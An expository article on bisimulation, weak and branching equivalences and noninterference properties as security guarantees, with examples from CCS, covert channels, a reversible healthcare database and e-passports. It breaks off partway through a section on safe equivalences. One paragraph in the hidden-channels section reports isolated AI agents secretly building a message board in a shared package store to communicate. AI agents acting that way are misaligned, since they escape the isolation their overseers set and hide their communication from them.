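# Behavioural equivalence and bisimulation as security guarantees for systems with learned components

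## What it means for two systems to behave the same

In theoretical computer science, a behavioural equivalence is a relation that counts two systems as the same when an observer of a specified kind cannot tell them apart, however much they differ internally. The best-known precise form is bisimulation, which David Park and Robin Milner introduced around 1980. It requires two systems to match each other's steps, one by one, for as long as they run.

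Engineers use behavioural equivalences to swap one component for another, or to shrink a model before they analyse it. Security researchers also use them to show that a system keeps a secret. If the system behaves exactly the same whichever secret it holds, nobody can work out the secret by watching it. Researchers now apply this reasoning to systems with learned components, mainly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a written specification.

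Two systems are equivalent only with respect to a particular observer. The observer is whoever draws conclusions from the system, and is defined by what they can see, what they can do and what they already know. For example, two programs can be equivalent to someone who only reads their output but different to someone who also measures how long they take to run.

### Transition systems and traces

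The usual mathematical model of a running system is a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a set of labelled steps. A step s –a→ t means that the system can move from state s to state t by performing action a. The model contains nothing else about a state, so only the steps can distinguish one state from another. A system is deterministic if each state has at most one step for each action. Otherwise it is nondeterministic, meaning that the model leaves some choices open without assigning probabilities to them.

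Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS) is a compact notation for such systems. The process 0 does nothing. The process a.P performs a and continues as P. P + Q can start with any step of P or of Q, and P | Q runs P and Q side by side. Writers usually drop a final 0, so a.b means "do a, then b, then stop".

A trace is a finite sequence of actions that a system can perform from its starting state, and two systems are trace equivalent if they have the same traces. For example, a.(b + c) and a.b + a.c are trace equivalent because each has exactly four traces: the empty sequence, a, a then b, and a then c.

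If a is inserting a coin, b is pressing the coffee button and c is pressing the tea button, then the machine a.(b + c) takes the coin and leaves both buttons working. The machine a.b + a.c selects a drink when it takes the coin, so a customer who wants coffee may find that only the tea button works. Bisping's thesis chapter *Preliminaries* makes the same point in terms of deadlock. A user who insists on one particular action always gets it from a system of the first form but may get stuck with one of the second. The chapter also explains how such open choices arise, using the example of two philosophers who compete for one fork. The model does not specify who gets the fork, though in a running system a scheduler decides. An outside observer finds out only when one of the philosophers starts to eat.

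### Bisimulation and the matching game

Trace equivalence misses the difference because it looks only at whole sequences and not at the options open along the way. Bisimulation looks at both. A relation R between states is a bisimulation if, for every pair of states s and t that it relates and every action a:

- for each step s –a→ s′ there is a step t –a→ t′ such that R relates s′ and t′;
- for each step t –a→ t′ there is a step s –a→ s′ such that R relates s′ and t′.

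Two states are bisimilar if at least one bisimulation relates them, so to prove bisimilarity it is enough to write down one relation and check its steps. Suppose one clock has a single state t that ticks back to itself, and another ticks from u to v and from v back to u. The relation that pairs t with u and t with v is a bisimulation because, from either pair, both clocks can tick, and the tick leads to the other pair. Checking these two pairs is enough to show that the clocks match at every step, even though they run forever.

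No bisimulation relates the two drinks machines, a.b + a.c and a.(b + c). The first machine can take an a-step to the state b. The second machine's only a-step leads to b + c, so a bisimulation relating the machines would also have to relate b to b + c. This is impossible because b + c can perform c and b cannot.

Sobociński's lecture slides *Bisimulation, Games & Hennessy Milner logic* describe bisimilarity as a game between an attacker and a defender, starting from a pair of states. In each round, the attacker picks one of the two states and makes a step from it, and the defender must make a step with the same label from the other state. The next round starts from the resulting pair. The attacker wins if the defender cannot match a step, and the defender wins if the attacker has no step to make or the game goes on forever. Two states are bisimilar exactly when the defender has a winning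 strategy.

Because the attacker can change sides between rounds, the game can distinguish systems that would otherwise pass as equivalent. For example, a.(b + c) + a can do everything a.(b + c) can, but it can also perform a and then stop. If the attacker had to stay on one side for the whole game, the defender could match every move from either side. An attacker who can change sides moves to the stopped state, waits for the defender to reach b + c, then switches and plays b, which the defender cannot match. *Preliminaries* uses a version of this example, in which a troll takes the fork and does nothing with it, to separate bisimilarity from mutual simulation, the weaker relation in which each system can imitate the other but the roles never change mid-run.

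Graph isomorphism is stricter than bisimilarity, because it requires two systems to have the same states and arrows up to renaming. It distinguishes some systems that no observer of their actions could tell apart. For example, merging two identical dead-end states produces a system that is not isomorphic to the original.

Real systems take many steps that outsiders do not see, and modellers label all of these τ. In weak bisimulation, the defender may answer a τ-step with any number of τ-steps, including none, and may put any number of τ-steps before and after a visible action. Under these rules a.τ.b and a.b are equivalent. But a + b and τ.a + τ.b are not, because each internal step in the second system rules out one of the visible actions. The attacker takes the internal step to a, and the defender can only stay at a + b. The attacker then changes sides and plays b, which the defender cannot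 match from a.

Weak bisimulation treats one internal step and a million internal steps as equivalent, but an observer with a clock can tell them apart. A security argument based on weak bisimulation therefore assumes that the observer does not measure time.

### What bisimilarity preserves

In 1980, Matthew Hennessy and Milner devised a small logic for describing the experiments an observer can perform on a system. Its formulas are built from "true" using negation, conjunction ("and") and the form ⟨a⟩φ, which holds in a state if some a-step leads from it to a state where φ holds. The formula ⟨a⟩(⟨b⟩true ∧ ⟨c⟩true) holds for a.(b + c), because both b and c are possible after a, but it fails for a.b + a.c.

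Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of Hennessy–Milner logic, so any property expressible in this logic that has been proved for one system also holds for the other. The converse, that states satisfying the same formulas are bisimilar, can fail when formulas are finite. It holds if the system is image-finite, meaning that each state has only finitely many successors under each action.

Suppose s and t satisfy the same formulas, s has a step s –a→ s′, and no a-successor of t satisfies the same formulas as s′. Then for each a-successor of t, there is a formula that holds in s′ and fails in that successor. Joining these formulas with "and" and putting ⟨a⟩ in front gives a formula that holds for s and fails for t, which contradicts the assumption. The proof needs the condition because with infinitely many successors this formula would be infinitely long. *Preliminaries* allows infinite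 conjunctions, so it doesn't need the condition.

Two systems can satisfy the same finite formulas without being bisimilar, as a variant of the clock example that Hurd uses for this purpose in *Bisimulation Games* shows. On its first tick, one system turns into a clock that will tick n more times and then break, for any number n. The second system has the same choices but can also turn into a clock that never breaks. If the attacker chooses the everlasting clock, the defender has to commit to some n and is stuck after n more ticks, so the systems are not bisimilar. No finite formula distinguishes them, however, because a formula with k nested steps can describe only k steps of behaviour, and over k steps an everlasting clock behaves the same as one with at least k ticks left.

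Bisimilarity is also a congruence for the operators of CCS. If P and P′ are bisimilar, then so are P | Q and P′ | Q for every Q, and the same holds for prefixing, choice and restriction, which hides a channel from the outside. An engineer who has shown once that two components are bisimilar can therefore exchange them inside any larger system built with these operators.

Trace equivalence is also a congruence for these operators, as *Preliminaries* notes, so the advantage of bisimilarity is that replacing a component with an equivalent one preserves more of the system's behaviour, including whether it can deadlock. If each drinks machine is combined with a customer who inserts a coin and will press only the coffee button, the two combined systems still have the same traces, but bisimilarity distinguishes them because only one can get stuck.

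Parallel composition and restriction preserve weak bisimilarity, but choice does not. For example, τ.a and a are weakly bisimilar, but τ.a + b and a + b are not, because τ.a + b can take an internal step that removes the option of doing b. None of these results covers environments that the operators cannot express, such as one where a neighbour measures the component's power draw.

### How to check a finite system

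Partition refinement is the standard method for computing all bisimilar pairs of states in a finite system at once. It starts by assuming that all states are equivalent, then splits them into smaller groups, called blocks, when their steps show that they are not equivalent. A block V is stable under a block U if, for every action, either all states of V have a step labelled with that action into U or none do. If this condition fails for some action, U is a splitter, and the algorithm separates the states of V that have such a step from those that do not.

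A small example server has five states. It is idle in states 1 and 3, busy in state 2, and crashed in state 5. In state 4 it is idle but has a fault, so when it accepts a request it may become busy or crash.

- 1 –request→ 2
- 2 –reply→ 3
- 3 –request→ 2
- 4 –request→ 2 and 4 –request→ 5
- 5 has no steps

| Round | Splitter | Reason for the split | Blocks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
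| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 1, 3 and 4 can take a request, 2 can reply, 5 can do neither | {1, 3, 4}, {2}, {5} |
| 2 | {5} | only 4 can reach the crash by a request | {1, 3}, {4}, {2}, {5} |

States 1 and 3 both have a request step into {2} and no other step, so the partition is stable and the algorithm stops. States 1 and 3 are therefore bisimilar. State 4 has the same traces as state 1, because a crash after a request only cuts short a sequence that was possible anyway, but it is not bisimilar to either state.

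The method is sound because it separates two states only when one has a step that the other cannot match. It is complete because, once every block is stable, the relation "in the same block" is a bisimulation. It always terminates because each round adds at least one block, and n states can fill at most n blocks.

The running time of partition refinement depends on how the algorithm updates its blocks. For n states and m steps, an early algorithm by Kanellakis and Smolka takes time proportional to m·n in the worst case, and one by Paige and Tarjan takes time proportional to m·log n. With a million states and ten million steps, that is about ten trillion operations for the first and two hundred million for the second. The second is faster because it leaves the largest piece of a split block in place and moves only the smaller ones. In the server example, the first round moves two states and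 the second moves one. A piece that moves has at most half the states of its old block, so no state moves more than log₂ n times.

Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022) proved in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* that partition refinement cannot do much better than this. They constructed families of deterministic systems with just two actions on which every sequential partition-refinement algorithm needs time of order (m + n)·log n. A linear-time algorithm exists for deterministic systems with a single action, but it relies on a different technique. They also showed that adding that algorithm's main trick to partition refinement does not remove the log n factor once there are two actions.

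Trace equivalence is coarser than bisimilarity but generally harder to check. The usual method tracks the set of all states the system could be in after each sequence of actions. In the server example, one request leads from state 4 to the set {2, 5} and from state 1 to {2}. A system with n states has 2ⁿ such sets, and in bad cases the method has to examine a large share of them. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

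The two relations coincide on deterministic systems, as *Weak Bisimulation Finiteness of Pushdown Systems With Deterministic ε-Transitions Is 2-ExpTime-Complete* (2026) points out, so partition refinement decides both there. The paper itself studies systems that can have infinitely many states. A pushdown system has finitely many control states and a stack that can grow without limit, which makes it a natural model of recursive programs. The paper shows that deciding whether such a system is weakly bisimilar to some finite one takes doubly exponential time, provided that its internal steps are deterministic. This is a large improvement on the earlier procedure, whose bound grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

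Even finite systems become large quickly, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components running in parallel. An analyst can reduce this problem by replacing each component with a smaller version, made by merging its bisimilar states, before combining the components.

### Hidden channels

All of these methods start from a list of actions, and information can leave a system through something that is not on the list. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives the classic account. A customer hands confidential data to someone else's service program. Access controls can stop the service from reading anything else, but they cannot stop it from passing on the data it was given. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from transmitting information to anyone except its caller.

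Lampson lists the bill as one way around such a constraint. The owner of the service has to receive a copy, and the service can choose an amount whose digits encode part of the customer's data. A bill that can take any of 1,024 amounts carries up to ten bits. Restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He proposed letting the customer determine the amount, for instance by computing it in advance from published rates.

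A hidden channel is a way for information to pass that the design did not intend for communication. The amount on a bill is meant to state a price, so it serves as a hidden channel when it carries customer data. Security texts also use the term "covert channel", but its meaning varies. Lampson counts the bill among "legitimate channels" and reserves "covert" for effects not intended to carry information at all, such as the load that a program puts on the machine. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, collects five competing definitions and prefers to call a channel covert if it lets a process transfer information in a way that the system's security policy forbids. Making the term depend on a stated policy seems right, because the same bill is harmless if the customer does not mind the owner knowing the data.

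A service can signal to another program by varying its disk use, which the other program detects as changes in the machine's speed. Lampson observed that, with suitable coding, any nonzero effect can carry the message reliably, so making the effect smaller slows the signal but does not stop it.

A recent example involves AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They built the board inside a shared store of software packages meant for installing programs.

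A proof of equivalence does not reveal channels that the model leaves out. Suppose a modeller lists the replies of Lampson's service as actions but omits the bill. Two runs on different customer data may then be bisimilar in the model even though the service's owner receives different amounts. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to an observer who never sees the bill.

### Two uses of equivalence in security

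Lampson's approach was to enumerate the channels and block each one, but he doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Noninterference instead requires that what the public observer sees stay the same if the confidential users act differently or are removed altogether. This covers every channel in the model, including any that nobody has recognised as a channel. Several formal versions exist, and they differ mainly in how they treat nondeterminism.

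Noninterference compares a system with itself under different secrets. An older use of equivalence compares a system with its specification, a simpler system that is evidently correct. *A Calculus for Cryptographic Protocols* (Abadi and Gordon, 1997) makes both kinds of comparison. Its spi calculus is a language for security protocols, similar in spirit to CCS. Processes in the spi calculus can create channels and pass them to one another, and the language includes operations for encryption.

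In their simplest example A sends a message M to B over a private channel, and B then does something with it, written F(M). Write Inst(M) for the whole protocol and P ≃ Q for the claim that no third process running alongside can tell P from Q. Abadi and Gordon state two properties:

- Authenticity: Inst(M) ≃ Spec(M) for every M. The specification Spec(M) is the same protocol with a "magical" B, who knows M from the start and acts on it whatever arrives.
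- Secrecy: Inst(M) ≃ Inst(M′) for every M and M′, provided that F(M) ≃ F(M′). The proviso is there because B might reveal the message later by what it does with it.

A system provides authenticity if it behaves the same as its specification, which rules out an attacker who makes the recipient, B, act on a forged message. Secrecy means that the system's behaviour stays the same when the secret changes.

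Only the comparison across secrets expresses the confidentiality claim, as a change that Abadi and Gordon make to an encrypted version of the protocol shows. In the encrypted version, A sends M over a public channel, encrypted under a key that A and B share. They then have B publish the key after receiving the message, and change the specification in the same way. The protocol still matches its specification, so the authenticity equation holds. But both now reveal M to anyone who kept a copy of the encrypted message, so the secrecy equation fails.

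A specification can still help with confidentiality, but only if the specification itself does not reveal the secret. If Spec(M) ≃ Spec(M′), then Inst(M) ≃ Spec(M) ≃ Spec(M′) ≃ Inst(M′), so the implementation does not reveal it either. The middle equivalence compares systems with different secrets, so the analyst must still prove confidentiality, but for a simpler system. All three links must be full equivalences for the same observer. Refinement, which lets an implementation keep only some of the specification's behaviours, is not enough.

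The relation used to compare processes must be chosen carefully when they handle secrets. A process that sends M encrypted under a fresh key, and never reveals the key, transmits different data for different messages. A bisimulation that matched the transmitted terms literally would distinguish these cases, although no attacker can exploit the difference. The relation ≃ ignores the difference because it depends only on what some process in the surroundings could find out. It is an observational equivalence, which is a behavioural equivalence whose observer sees only external actions and may place the system in any surroundings. A direct proof of ≃ must therefore cover infinitely many possible attackers. With a suitably adapted bisimulation, exhibiting one relation and checking its steps is enough to establish the equivalence against all of them.

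"Every possible attacker" means every attacker the calculus can express. In the spi calculus, the only way to decrypt a message is to have its key. The calculus doesn't model timing or the length of encrypted messages, though in practice both often leak information. Abadi and Gordon note that it also doesn't model probability or the amount of computation required, so the comparison leaves out an attacker who has some small chance of guessing a key.

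## A database shared by confidential and public users

Bisimulation finds hidden channels that a comparison of traces misses, as long as the model represents the behaviour involved. Suppose a database answers queries from the public and a confidential user can take it offline. In CCS the simplest such system is l + h, where l is a public query and h is the confidential user's action. Performing h makes l unavailable without any visible sign, so the public user can infer from every answered query that the confidential user has not acted yet.

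To check for noninterference, an analyst compares the system with h forbidden to the system with h hidden. Forbidding h leaves l. Hiding h turns it into an internal step, which gives l + τ. The two are trace equivalent because both have the same visible traces, the empty one and l. But they are not weakly bisimilar, because l + τ can take an internal step after which the query l is impossible, while l alone has no such step.

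Focardi and Gorrieri (2001), in *Classification of Security Properties*, study this leak in an access monitor that guards two one-bit records, one confidential and one public. Confidential users may read both records but write only the confidential one. Public users may write both but read only the public one. In one version, confidential users can also stop the monitor. The public traces stay the same, but the public user can now infer from every reply that nobody has stopped the monitor.

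Focardi and Gorrieri showed that deadlocks of this kind can carry arbitrary data, even though a public user who gets no reply can never be sure that the monitor has stopped. They used a monitor that a confidential user can block by announcing a write and withholding the value, and release by supplying the value. Their channel uses three copies of this monitor. One stands for the bit 0, one stands for the bit 1, and the third is used to signal when the receiver should look. The sender blocks the copies for 0 and 1, then releases the one that stands for the bit to be sent. The receiver queries both, and only the released copy answers. The receiver also signals back to the sender, which is allowed because public users may pass information to confidential ones. The channel is weakly bisimilar to a process that may emit some random bits at the start and then repeats every input bit as output.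 Their tool CoSeC can check this automatically.

Like weak bisimilarity, testing equivalence detects deadlocks. It compares the experiments that two systems may pass and must pass. Focardi and Gorrieri rejected it because of how it treats endless internal activity. When they added a periodic backup, which is a loop of internal steps, to the stoppable monitor, testing equivalence could distinguish no more than trace equivalence and the monitor passed, although it still failed under weak bisimilarity.

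Weak bisimilarity achieves this by assuming that a system eventually leaves any internal loop it can leave. This assumption can hide a leak. Let D be a process that can either perform l or take an internal step back to D. Then l + h.D passes the comparison, although the public user may wait forever for l after h.

### Five security properties

Let H be the set of confidential actions. P \ H is the process P with those actions forbidden, P / H is P with them hidden, and ≈ is weak bisimilarity. Bisimulation-based Strong Nondeterministic Non-Interference (BSNNI), the simplest of the five properties, requires P \ H ≈ P / H. The process l + h fails it, but l + h.l passes because hiding h gives l + τ.l, where the public user can still perform l after the internal step τ.

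BSNNI covers only the case where nothing confidential happens and the case where the confidential user is willing to perform every confidential action the system offers. It does not cover a user who starts an interaction and then abandons it. *Noninterference Analysis of Reversible Systems* (Esposito, Aldini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with the process l + h₁.h₂.l. Hiding both confidential actions gives l + τ.τ.l, which is weakly bisimilar to l, so the process passes. But a confidential user who performs h₁ and then refuses h₂ leaves the public user with l + τ, the leak from the opening example. Focardi and Gorrieri's original monitor also passes BSNNI, but a confidential user can block it by requesting a record and never accepting the answer. They fixed this by adding a buffer for answers and by making a write request and its value a single action.

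Bisimulation-based Non-Deducibility on Composition (BNDC) closes the gap by considering every possible confidential user. Write P ∥_L Q for P and Q running side by side, where they must perform the actions in L together and perform all others independently. P satisfies BNDC if

P \ H ≈ ((P ∥_L Q) / L) \ H

for every set L of confidential actions and every process Q that performs only confidential actions. The right-hand side is what the public user sees when Q is the confidential user. Under trace equivalence this quantifier would add nothing, because Focardi and Gorrieri proved that the comparison of P \ H with P / H already covers every confidential user. It matters only once the observer can notice a deadlock.

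There are infinitely many possible users Q, so a tool cannot try them one at a time. Fabio Martinelli proved that BNDC is nevertheless decidable for finite systems, but Focardi and Gorrieri wanted a condition that refers only to the system itself. The remaining three properties replace or supplement the quantifier with conditions on every state that P can reach:

- Strong BSNNI (SBSNNI) requires every reachable state to satisfy BSNNI.
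- Persistent BNDC (P-BNDC) requires every reachable state to satisfy BNDC.
- Strong BNDC (SBNDC) requires each confidential step to leave the public view unchanged.

SBSNNI and P-BNDC are the same property. The table lists the five properties from weakest to strictest, with example processes from Esposito and colleagues that satisfy a weaker property but not a stricter one.

| Property | Condition | Passes here but fails the next row |
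|---|---|---|
| BSNNI | P \ H ≈ P / H | l + h₁.h₂.l |
| BNDC | P \ H ≈ ((P ∥_L Q) / L) \ H for all such L and Q | l + l.l + l.h.l |
| SBSNNI, P-BNDC | P′ \ H ≈ P′ / H for every reachable P′ | τ.l + l.l + h.l |
| SBNDC | P′ \ H ≈ P″ \ H for every reachable P′ and every confidential step P′ –h→ P″ | none |

To see why SBSNNI covers every confidential user although its definition includes none, suppose that the system in state P′ performs h together with some user Q and moves to P″. The public user sees at most an internal step, which the defender must match from P′ \ H, where no confidential action can happen.

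1. P′ satisfies BSNNI, so P′ \ H ≈ P′ / H.
2. P′ / H can take the same step as an internal one and reach P″ / H. The defender can therefore answer with zero or more internal steps that lead to a state equivalent to P″ / H.
3. P″ satisfies BSNNI too, so that state is also equivalent to P″ \ H, and the argument starts again from there.

Nothing in these steps depends on what Q is or what it will do next.

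A tool can check SBSNNI for a finite system with one equivalence computation. It makes two copies of the transition system, deletes the confidential steps from one and relabels them τ in the other, then sorts the states of both copies into blocks of equivalent states. The system passes if every state is in the same block as its counterpart in the other copy. Checking SBNDC requires only the copy without confidential steps. The system passes if, for every deleted step, the states before and after it are in the same block.

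The processes that separate these properties also show what the weaker ones allow. After its first l, the process l + l.l + l.h.l may stop, offer a second l, or offer it only after h. The process satisfies BNDC because, even without h, a second l may or may not occur. But if whatever resolves this choice always selects l.h.l, a second l occurs only if the confidential user has performed h. The process fails SBSNNI because it can reach h.l, which fails BSNNI. In τ.l + l.l + h.l, performing h removes the option of two public actions in a row. This process satisfies SBSNNI because an internal step can also remove that option, but it fails SBNDC because the public view before h differs from the view afterwards.

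Another property, lazy security, avoids the problem by requiring the public view to be deterministic. It comes from work on CSP, a process language related to CCS. Focardi and Gorrieri consider it too strict for concurrent systems because it rejects l.a + l.b even when all three actions are public, so there is no secret to leak. They proved that lazy security coincides with BNDC on systems with a deterministic public view and no endless internal activity.

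### A channel that opens when steps are undone

Esposito and colleagues apply these properties to a healthcare database that passes some of its users' data to a machine-learning module for training. Users can log in with a password (pwd), with single sign-on (sso) or with two-factor authentication (2fa). The database may use data for training only if the user logged in with sso or 2fa, and users must not find out whether it used theirs. If it required sso or 2fa only when it was going to use the data, users could infer the decision from the login method. The database therefore sometimes requires sso or 2fa even when it leaves the data out of the training set.

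The model is a process called Auth, in which h is the confidential message to the machine-learning module:

Auth = pwd.Auth + h.sso.Auth + h.2fa.Auth + τ.(τ.sso.Auth + τ.2fa.Auth)

The last term is the decoy. One internal step rules out the password, and another selects one of the strong methods.

The decoy works as long as the system only runs forward. With h hidden, one internal step can take Auth to a state that offers only single sign-on. With h forbidden, the decoy's two internal steps can take it to an equivalent state. The same holds for two-factor authentication, so the two versions are weakly bisimilar. Auth also satisfies SBSNNI, because h is available only in its initial state.

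Some systems can also run backward. Esposito and colleagues give the example of UndoDB, a reverse debugger that the database system SAP HANA integrates to help engineers trace failures. Suppose a user logs in by single sign-on and the database then undoes its steps. If the login was a decoy, undoing the login and one internal step leads to a state that offers both strong methods but no password. If the database sent h, undoing the login and h leads straight to the initial state, where the password is available again. A user who can see which methods are available during the rollback can therefore tell whether the database selected the data for training.

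Weak bisimulation misses this because it ignores the states that a system passes through while it takes internal steps. Branching bisimulation, a stricter relation that Rob van Glabbeek and Peter Weijland developed, takes them into account. If a branching bisimulation R relates s to t and there is a step s –a→ s′, then one of the following must hold, and the same applies with s and t exchanged:

- a is internal and R relates s′ to t;
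- t can take zero or more internal steps to a state u, and u has a step u –a→ t′, such that R relates s to u and s′ to t′.

Weak bisimulation does not require R to relate s to u. For example, τ.a + a + b and τ.a + b are weakly bisimilar, because the second process can match the direct a-step by taking its internal step first. They are not branching bisimilar, because that internal step leads to a state where b is no longer possible. Auth fails for the same reason. The version with h forbidden can match the hidden h only by passing through the decoy's intermediate state, which does not offer the password.

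In 1990, Rocco De Nicola, Ugo Montanari and Frits Vaandrager defined a weak bisimulation in which systems must match each other's backward steps, which undo earlier ones, as well as their forward steps. Each system must go back along the path it took. They proved that this bisimulation coincides with branching bisimilarity, so an analyst can check a reversible system on its ordinary forward model, without recording any history.

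Branching bisimilarity is also faster to check than weak bisimilarity. For n states and m steps, Esposito and colleagues cite a bound of order n²·m·log n for weak bisimilarity and m·log n for branching bisimilarity. With a thousand states and ten thousand steps, that is about a hundred billion operations against a hundred thousand, ignoring constant factors.

Each of the five properties has a branching version, which uses branching bisimilarity in place of ≈, and the order from weakest to strictest stays the same. A process can pass the branching version of one property and still fail the ordinary version of a stricter one. For example, l + h₁.h₂.l passes the branching version of BSNNI but fails ordinary BNDC, because neither version of BSNNI covers a user who stops after h₁. Conversely, if P and Q are weakly but not branching bisimilar and contain no confidential actions, P + h.Q passes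 all five weak properties and fails all five branching ones.

Whether Auth is secure depends on whether a public user can trigger a rollback and see its effects. If nobody can, the failed branching check is a false alarm, and Esposito and colleagues accept the result of the weak bisimilarity check. Their evidence for the leak comes from a model of a login policy, not an attack on a working database. The leak is easy to fix in the model. If the decoy selects its login method in one internal step, as τ.sso.Auth + τ.2fa.Auth, it has the same structure as the confidential branch, and the two versions become branching bisimilar.

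### Probabilities and timing

So far the models say which steps are possible but not how likely they are. Esposito, Aldini and Bernardo (2025), in *Noninterference Analysis of Irreversible Systems and Reversible Systems*, extend the five properties to systems that make random choices as well as open ones. They replace ≈ with a probabilistic bisimilarity, under which equivalent states must reach each class of equivalent states with equal probability. Write [p]P ⊕ [q]Q for a random choice that continues as P with probability p and as Q with probability q. One of their examples is

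E = l + l.([0.5]h₁.l₁ ⊕ [0.5]h₂.l₂) + l.([0.5]l₁ ⊕ [0.5]l₂)

When the confidential actions are forbidden, the middle term stops after l, just as the first term does. When they are hidden, it produces l₁ or l₂ with probability 0.5 each, like the last term. The first and last terms already provide both behaviours, so E passes BSNNI. But if the confidential user allows h₁ and refuses h₂, then after l the middle term produces l₁ with probability 0.5 and otherwise stops. No other term behaves like this, so E fails BNDC.

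The confidential user's refusal causes this leak, and it would remain visible if open choices replaced the random ones. A different process isolates what probabilities add:

τ.([0.5]l₁ ⊕ [0.5]l₂) + h.([0.9]l₁ ⊕ [0.1]l₂)

If the model records only that l₁ and l₂ are both possible, the two terms behave alike once h is hidden, so the process passes BSNNI. It fails when the probabilities are included, because the state after h reaches l₁ with probability 0.9 and no state of the version without h does. An observer learns little from one run, but over twenty runs in which h happens each time, l₁ appears eighteen times on average, compared with ten if h never happens.

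A public user can also learn a secret from response times. In a stochastic process algebra, every activity has a rate r, and the probability that it finishes within time t is 1 − e^(−rt). If the database normally answers a query at rate 1 per second but at rate 0.1 after a confidential action, the probability that a public user gets the answer within a second falls from about 0.63 to about 0.10 after that action. The two cases are still weakly bisimilar because each offers the same action.

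Romanello, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *A Lumpability-Driven Taxonomy of Strong and Weak Stochastic Bisimilarities*, compare six relations that take rates into account. There are three kinds, and each has a strong version and a weak one that abstracts from internal activities:

- Ordinary bisimilarity compares the total rates at which equivalent states move to each other class.
- Exact bisimilarity compares the total rates at which the system enters them, which also makes equivalent states equally likely in the long run.
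- Strict bisimilarity compares both.

All three concern the rates of whole classes, so an analyst can merge equivalent states and still compute exact long-run probabilities. The two database states in the example are not equivalent under weak ordinary bisimilarity because they answer at different rates.

Researchers have built noninterference properties on the weak ordinary and weak exact relations, neither of which implies the other. These properties cover both functional and timing channels. Nobody has yet used the strict relations this way, and Romanello and colleagues leave open how far the ordering of the six relations carries over to the security properties built on them. Their models assume that every activity takes an exponentially distributed time, so a channel that depends on a fixed delay needs a different model.

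### Replacing and combining components

If P ≈ Q, then P satisfies each of the five security properties exactly when Q does. This is because forbidding confidential actions, hiding them, and adding a confidential user all preserve weak bisimilarity, so each side of a comparison for P is equivalent to the same side for Q. The same holds for the branching versions. An analyst can therefore merge equivalent states first and check the smaller system. For example, Focardi and Gorrieri found that the stoppable monitor with backup is weakly bisimilar to the one without backup, so the security result for the simpler monitor applies to both.

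This works only if the comparison of P with Q keeps confidential actions visible under their own names. The processes l + h and l + τ look identical once h is hidden, but l + h leaks, while l + τ is trivially secure because it contains no confidential actions. A replacement that looks the same to the public may therefore not be equally secure.

Combining secure components preserves only some of these security properties. Parallel composition and restriction in CCS preserve SBSNNI and SBNDC, so a tool can check each component separately instead of building the much larger combined system. Martinelli showed that parallel composition does not preserve BNDC. Choice preserves none of the five properties. For example, the processes l and h are each secure, but l + h is the leaking database from the beginning of this section.

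The branching version of SBSNNI is guaranteed to carry over from components to their parallel combination only if the components do not synchronise on confidential actions. Esposito and colleagues give the example of h + l₁ + τ and h + l₂ + τ, which both satisfy the property. If they run in parallel and must perform h jointly, that one step ends both. If h is forbidden, they can end only one after the other, passing through a state where one public action is no longer available but the other still is. Branching bisimulation distinguishes the two cases because of this intermediate state, so the combination fails. The branching version of SBNDC carries over without this condition.

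Whether the combination in the example passes also depends on how the model represents a joint action. CCS turns it into an internal step, which remains possible when confidential actions are forbidden, so the combination passes.

In the probabilistic setting, Esposito and colleagues prove that parallel composition preserves the branching relation, but they give no such result for the weak relation. Parallel composition and hiding preserve all six stochastic relations, though some are not preserved by choice or by adding an action in front of a process.

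### Electronic passports

Trace equivalence and bisimilarity have led to different verdicts on a deployed system, the electronic passport. A passport's chip communicates with readers by radio, and its protocol should stop outsiders from recognising the same passport on two occasions. Researchers express this requirement as an equivalence between the real system and an ideal one in which nobody uses a passport more than once. Those who based their proofs on trace equivalence concluded that the protocol meets the requirement. Filimonov, Horne, Mauw and Smith in 2019, and Horne and Mauw in 2021, used bisimilarity and concluded that a passport can be traced. The verdicts differ because bisimilarity lets the attacker test, during a run, which options are still open. Trace equivalence requires only that some run of the ideal system produce the same finished record, so the choice of which passport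 took part in which session can wait until the record is complete. Under bisimilarity, that choice has to be made step by step, and the attacker can pick the next move to test it. In practice, such an attacker relays messages between a reader and a nearby passport and observes whether the passport accepts them.

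## A program that prints its secret and still passes the test

A bisimilarity test exposed the flaw in the passport protocol, but a program that sometimes prints its secret can still pass such a test if the model does not specify which part of the program runs next.

*Safe Equivalences for Security Properties* (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2010) gives a short example. A sender holds a secret letter, either a or b, and passes it over a private channel to one of three receivers, called here Always-a, Always-b and Echo. Always-a prints a and Always-b prints b, whatever they receive. Echo prints the letter it receives, which is the secret. The model does not specify which receiver gets the letter. The sender sends it only once, so the other two receivers wait forever.

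### Why the two versions are bisimilar

S(a) is the system whose secret is a, and S(b) is the system whose secret is b. An observer sees the printed letter but not which receiver printed it. Passing the secret is an internal step, so each system starts with a choice between three internal steps.

| Receiver that gets the secret | S(a) then prints | S(b) then prints |
|---|---|---|
| Always-a | a | a |
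| Always-b | b | b |
| Echo | a | b |

In the matching game, the defender has an answer to every opening move:

- If the attacker passes the secret to Always-a or Always-b in one system, the defender uses the same receiver in the other.
- If the attacker passes the secret to Echo in S(a), which will then print a, the defender uses Always-a in S(b).
- If the attacker passes the secret to Echo in S(b), which will then print b, the defender uses Always-b in S(a).

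After any of these exchanges, both systems can print the same single letter and then stop, so the attacker cannot win. S(a) and S(b) are therefore bisimilar, even under the strict definition that counts every internal step. They also have the same traces, so checking trace equivalence would not reveal the problem either.

If bisimilarity is the test of sameness, this program therefore has Abadi and Gordon's secrecy property, although one of its receivers prints the secret.

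### Helpful and hostile choices

The fault lies in the definition of bisimulation, which requires that one system *can* match each step of the other, but not that it actually does. At run time, a scheduler chooses which receiver gets the letter. The printed letter reveals nothing about the secret only if the scheduler compensates for Echo. For example, if it uses Echo when the secret is a, it must use Always-a when the secret is b. Its choice must therefore depend on the secret in a way that helps hide it.

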